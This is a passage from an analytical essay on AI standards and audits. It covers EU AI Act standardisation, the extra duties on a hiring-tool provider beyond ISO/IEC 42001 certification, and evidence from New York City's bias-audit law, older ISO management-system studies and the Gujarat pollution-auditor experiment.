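The Commission replied that standardisation is a private, consensus-based activity and that its own job is to supervise it. Seven of its officials are registered observers in JTC 21. The Commission reviews every standard before citing it, anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and governments and the European Parliament can object after citation. The Commission also argued that a draft isn't yet part of EU law because it has no legal effect, so the court's ruling on access doesn't apply to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions.

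That argument is legally coherent, but it gives the public a right to read the rules only after the committee has chosen them. The ruling still has some practical value because the Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. A rejected applicant should now be able to request EN 18286, but would still have to buy ISO/IEC 42001.

The two sides describe the committee's balance differently. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But it says it holds no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. An "independent" expert could be a consultant with a technology company as a client, which is why the complaint asked about clients. A count of experts also doesn't measure how many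 hours each can spend on drafting, and a large company can pay someone to draft full-time.

The standard-setters and the Commission have a reasonable case for involving industry, because turning a legal duty into a test takes technical knowledge and companies will be the main users of the standards. CEN and CENELEC also say that harmonised standards create legal certainty and help turn regulation into "usable engineering practice". A presentation published by the Council of the European Union lists researchers, consumers and NGOs among those who agree on the content, and describes a task group set up to include more of them.

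Among these groups, Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group for the standards on risk management and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the work on inclusiveness. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC contributed to the first standard from the beginning.

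Their resources are modest, however. EU operating grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation, to cover their standards work in every field. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with long procedures, the cost of taking part and a lack of specialist skills. Rejected job applicants have no organisation of their own on the committee, though the trade unions and Equinet, the network of equality bodies, may represent some of their interests.

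On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency in how the standards bodies develop these texts (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman's recommendations are not binding. Publishing participants' affiliations would be an easy first step and would let outsiders check whether the complaint about dominance is true. Under the current code of conduct, participants who use what they heard in meetings must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

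### What the firm has to do beyond its certificate

The firm can reuse much of its ISO/IEC 42001 system to meet its EU legal duties, but in most places it has to add something about the product or the applicant.

| Task under the AI Act | What the firm already has | What it has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Document control, internal audits, trained staff | A comparison with EN 18286 and a plan to close the gaps |
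| Risk management | Risk register and impact assessment | A file for the ranking tool that starts from harm to applicants and justifies the ten-point limit on those grounds |
| Data | Its own data requirements | Evidence that the data represent the people who apply to its customers |
| Logs | Release records | Automatic records of model versions, times, rankings and recruiters' decisions |
| Human oversight | Instructions for employers | Design features that help recruiters to overrule a ranking, and tests of whether they do |
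| Conformity | A certificate for the management system | A technical file, a declaration of conformity, CE marking and registration in the EU database |

Testing human oversight will probably be the least familiar task. The JRC wants providers to test whether oversight measures work, with real people where necessary. The firm could place 20 strong CVs near the bottom of a trial ranking and count how many recruiters still pick out. If they pick out only two, the tool's "override" button offers little protection, and the firm might have to change how the tool displays its results.

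The firm also needs help from the model company. Under the Act, providers and their component suppliers are expected to set out in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider will get. This gives the firm a better argument in negotiations than its own management system did, but as a small customer it still has limited bargaining power.

After the sale, the firm has to monitor the tool and report serious incidents to the authorities. Employers must use the tool as instructed, assign competent people to oversee it and tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used to help make decisions about them. Knowing this makes it easier for applicants to ask for an explanation or complain.

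The firm shouldn't put all of this off until late 2027, because discrimination and data protection law already apply. It should also track its legal deadlines separately from the certifier's. Its certificate dates from 1 December 2026, so the first surveillance audit is due by 1 December 2027, one day before the Act's rules start to apply to hiring tools. At that audit, the auditors will check the management system against ISO/IEC 42001, and the firm will need to have finished a separate check of the tool against the Act.

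## Whether audits and certification change what organisations do

No published study appears to have measured whether operators that follow ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI RMF harm fewer people or run better AI systems than similar operators that don't. The closest evidence comes from a New York City law on hiring tools, older management-system standards, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

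### Few certificates and no comparisons

One reason for the gap is that few organisations hold a certificate. NovelVista, a training company, reports an estimate of about 350 certified organisations worldwide by mid-2026 and notes that ISO keeps no official count. The estimate comes from unnamed industry compilations, so it indicates only the order of magnitude. It is consistent with what the certification body BSI (2026) wrote in April, that only a small number of organisations had obtained certification. By comparison, Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, but does not include ISO/IEC 42001.

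Many more organisations express an interest in ISO/IEC 42001. In research published by BSI, which sells certification, 26% of organisations reported taking steps to align with the standard. Those steps could be anything from buying a copy of it to carrying out a full internal audit. Users of the AI RMF are even harder to count, because NIST issues no certificates for it.

Research on organisations that use these standards has so far consisted mostly of case studies and reports of benefits to the organisations themselves. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risk, cites two studies that report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations in logistics and clinical care implemented ISO/IEC 42001. A software supplier's better reputation does not help an applicant whom its software rejects. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how a British logistics company compared the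 standard's requirements with its existing management systems, especially for information security, to find gaps. The account is useful to a company planning the same exercise, but it covers only one company, so there is no comparison. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for language-model applications, calls the evidence on adoption thin and notes that accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

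Anyone who did compare certified and uncertified firms would also have to allow for possible differences in how the certified firms were audited. Tesseract Academy points out that certification bodies sold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for about 19 months before ISO published its standard for the certifiers, so two firms with the same certificate may have gone through quite different audits.

### New York's bias audits

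New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the law prescribes a calculation. For a tool that scores people, the auditor works out what share of each sex and racial group scored above the median, then divides each share by the highest one. The result is the impact ratio, for which the law sets no minimum.

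A correctly calculated impact ratio can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the ranking tool puts 50 of each above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which means men and women score above the median at the same rate. If the employer interviews only the top ten applicants and all ten are men, the published ratio is still 1.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked what employers had published four months after the law took effect. They trained 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. The students' searches and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides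 little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also could not see notices that employers send only after somebody applies.

Nobody outside the companies can know whether 95% of these employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose one employer gives the tool's ranking 50% of the weight, more than any other criterion, while another gives it 40% and an interview 45%. Only the first employer needs an audit, although both use the same software, and applicants can't see the weights at either company.

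An employer with no published audit may therefore have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Because of this ambiguity, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", researchers can't count the employers that fail to comply. Of 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. The city can fine an employer at most $1,500 a day for one continuing violation, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. An employer that posts a low impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) said that many tools on the market, perhaps most,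 fall below it. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers withheld the worst results, but the figures are what one would expect if they did.

A larger collection raises doubts about the audits themselves. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers did publish some unwelcome figures. But 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants, occasionally of most.

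Missing data can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 45 of 150 women, and the ratio is 0.6. If it selected all 50, the ratio is about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

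Some auditors used invented data, which the law permits when there is too little real data. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit measured that function's output rather than real applicants' scores. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential violations. Of their test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never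 reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator advised the caller to complain to the employer.

The department relied mainly on complaints, which suits this law badly because applicants rarely know that a tool has ranked them. It replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to start looking for violators on its own initiative. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that conducts these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

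None of these studies measured whether discrimination fell. The one definite change in conduct they record is at an employer that told Wright and colleagues it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fair its recruiters are without the tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. This may fill part of the gap, but most people a hiring tool rejects never become employees, so the study may not cover them.

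New York's experience applies to ISO/IEC 42001 most directly on scope. An operator also decides which of its systems its management system covers, and an outsider who finds no certificate for a product can't tell why. The results on published ratios apply less well, because certified operators don't have to publish such ratios.

### What happened with older standards

Research on older management-system standards goes back decades, and its main difficulty is that firms choose whether to certify. A well-run company finds certification easier, so it is more likely to seek it. If certified companies then have fewer accidents, the certificate may not be the reason. Researchers try to solve this by matching each certified firm with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and past performance and comparing their later results, but they can't match firms on how much the managers care, because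 no database records it.

In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel studied the effects of ISO 9001, the quality standard, by comparing nearly 1,000 matched companies in California. Companies that adopted the standard were much more likely to survive. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The benefits were therefore clearest for the business and weakest for reducing harm, although ISO 9001 was not designed to prevent injuries.

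ISO 14001, the environmental standard, is a closer parallel because the people harmed by a factory's pollution are usually not its customers. It also requires a management system without setting emission limits. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 US facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones did, even after the researchers controlled for each facility's past emissions and legal record and tried to correct for differences between facilities that choose certification and those that don't. This is probably the best evidence that a process standard can reduce harm to outsiders, although the correction for self-selection depends on statistical assumptions and is weaker than random assignment.

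An average can also include firms that certify and change nothing. Olivier Boiral visited nine certified organisations in Canada for *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) and found that many treated the standard as a ceremony, keeping documents in order for the auditors while daily work went on much as before. Nine cases can't establish how common this is. But if half of all certified firms improved and half only filed papers, a study of averages would show a modest benefit, and a customer couldn't tell from a firm's certificate which half it belonged to.

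Studies of ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, have often measured financial results instead of security. Podrecca, Culot and colleagues (2022), in *Information security and value creation*, found that certification improved profitability and labour productivity at US-listed companies. Counting security breaches would be more relevant but is harder, because companies don't notice every breach or report every one they notice. A firm with good monitoring may discover more breaches and look worse than a careless competitor. Counting complaints about AI systems has the same problem. If the firm with the ranking tool gives applicants a working complaints form, it will receive more complaints than a rival that hides its form.

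Researchers could study the effects of ISO 14001 because factories had to report emissions to the government whether or not they were certified. There is no similar record of how many good applicants each hiring tool rejected.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on auditors comes from an experiment, so it didn't need correcting for self-selection. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and reported to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

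Gujarat's audit rules already included safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their approval every two years. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and one that filed false reports could lose its approval. Even so, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. For the lower amount, some auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

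The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system with four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant could not choose another.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
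- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, at the same places and for the same pollutants.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

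Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the colleges' independent readings put the figure at 59%. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the independent readings put only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

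About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits was only 2.7 percentage points higher, which could easily be chance. This pattern arose because the regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity for a small excess, but did one or the other, or threatened to, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

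Duflo and colleagues acknowledge most of the result's limits. They tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began. A few very dirty plants account for part of the fall in pollution. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment lasted two years in one state, and the colleges might eventually have started to collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

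### What a back-check of an AI audit could measure

AI certification has the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's pollution audits, since the firm with the ranking tool chooses and pays its certification body. Impartiality rules are supposed to contain the problem, but Gujarat had similar rules. Nobody has checked whether AI auditors also falsify reports, and an international certification body with a reputation to protect may behave better than a small, unsupervised pollution auditor.

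The remedy is harder to apply to audits of AI management systems. A college could put the same kind of probe in the same chimney ten days later and compare the reading with a legal limit. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor mostly reports judgements, such as whether a risk assessment adequately reflects the firm's activities, so a second auditor's disagreement would not show which of them was right.

A back-checker can verify some parts of the audit, such as whether the firm has a bias report for each of its 12 releases. They could also rerun the test for version 4.2 on the same CVs, if the model company still offers the language model that version used. A matching result would show that the firm had reported its test honestly. To judge whether the tool is fair, the back-checker would need new CVs, reliable judgements of who was qualified and an agreed measure of fairness.

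New York City's Local Law 144 supplied a formula, but Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules still leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors and back-checkers followed the same standardised procedure for each pollutant.

The plants also cleaned up because they feared the regulator. A supplier can lose its certificate after an honest ISO/IEC 42001 audit, but that matters only if customers insist on certification.

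An accreditation body could still try a small version of the experiment. It could assign auditors at random to half of the hiring-tool suppliers that apply for certification, pay those auditors from a common fund and have a second team recheck one audit in five against a list of verifiable facts. A year later, researchers could run the same CVs through every supplier's tool and compare the two groups on several fairness measures. The main difficulty would be finding enough suppliers. Gujarat had 473 eligible plants in two regions, while there may be fewer certified organisations than that worldwide, and most of them don't sell hiring tools.

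### The case for process without thresholds

Defenders of management systems can accept most of this and still argue that the discipline is worth having. The auditor could catch the firm's missing bias test because the firm had a written release procedure, without anyone first agreeing on the right fairness measure. Preparing for certification can also help. The logistics company in *TVS Sidekick* compared the standard's requirements with its own practice and saw where to concentrate its efforts.

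The ISO 14001 results support them, since certified facilities cut their emissions under a standard that contains no limits. But those facilities also had to obey the Clean Air Act, which does set limits, and they could measure their progress in tonnes. The study is therefore weaker evidence for process standards in AI, which often has neither external limits nor a common unit of measurement. Hiring is closer to the emissions case than most uses of AI are, because discrimination law applies regardless of the standard and selection rates can at least be counted.

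An audit process can also do harm if it reassures people too much. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. An employer that reads "passed" may stop asking questions it would have asked about an unaudited tool.

Still, New York's experience gives the defenders a good argument that requiring a number is not enough. The city prescribed a formula, and most employers in the survey answered that it didn't apply to them. They did not have to list their tools or record why each one fell outside the law. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an operator to document its scope and justify the controls it leaves out, so an auditor can at least ask to see the reasoning. If New York had required the same, the department's inspectors could have asked those 23 employers for this documentation.
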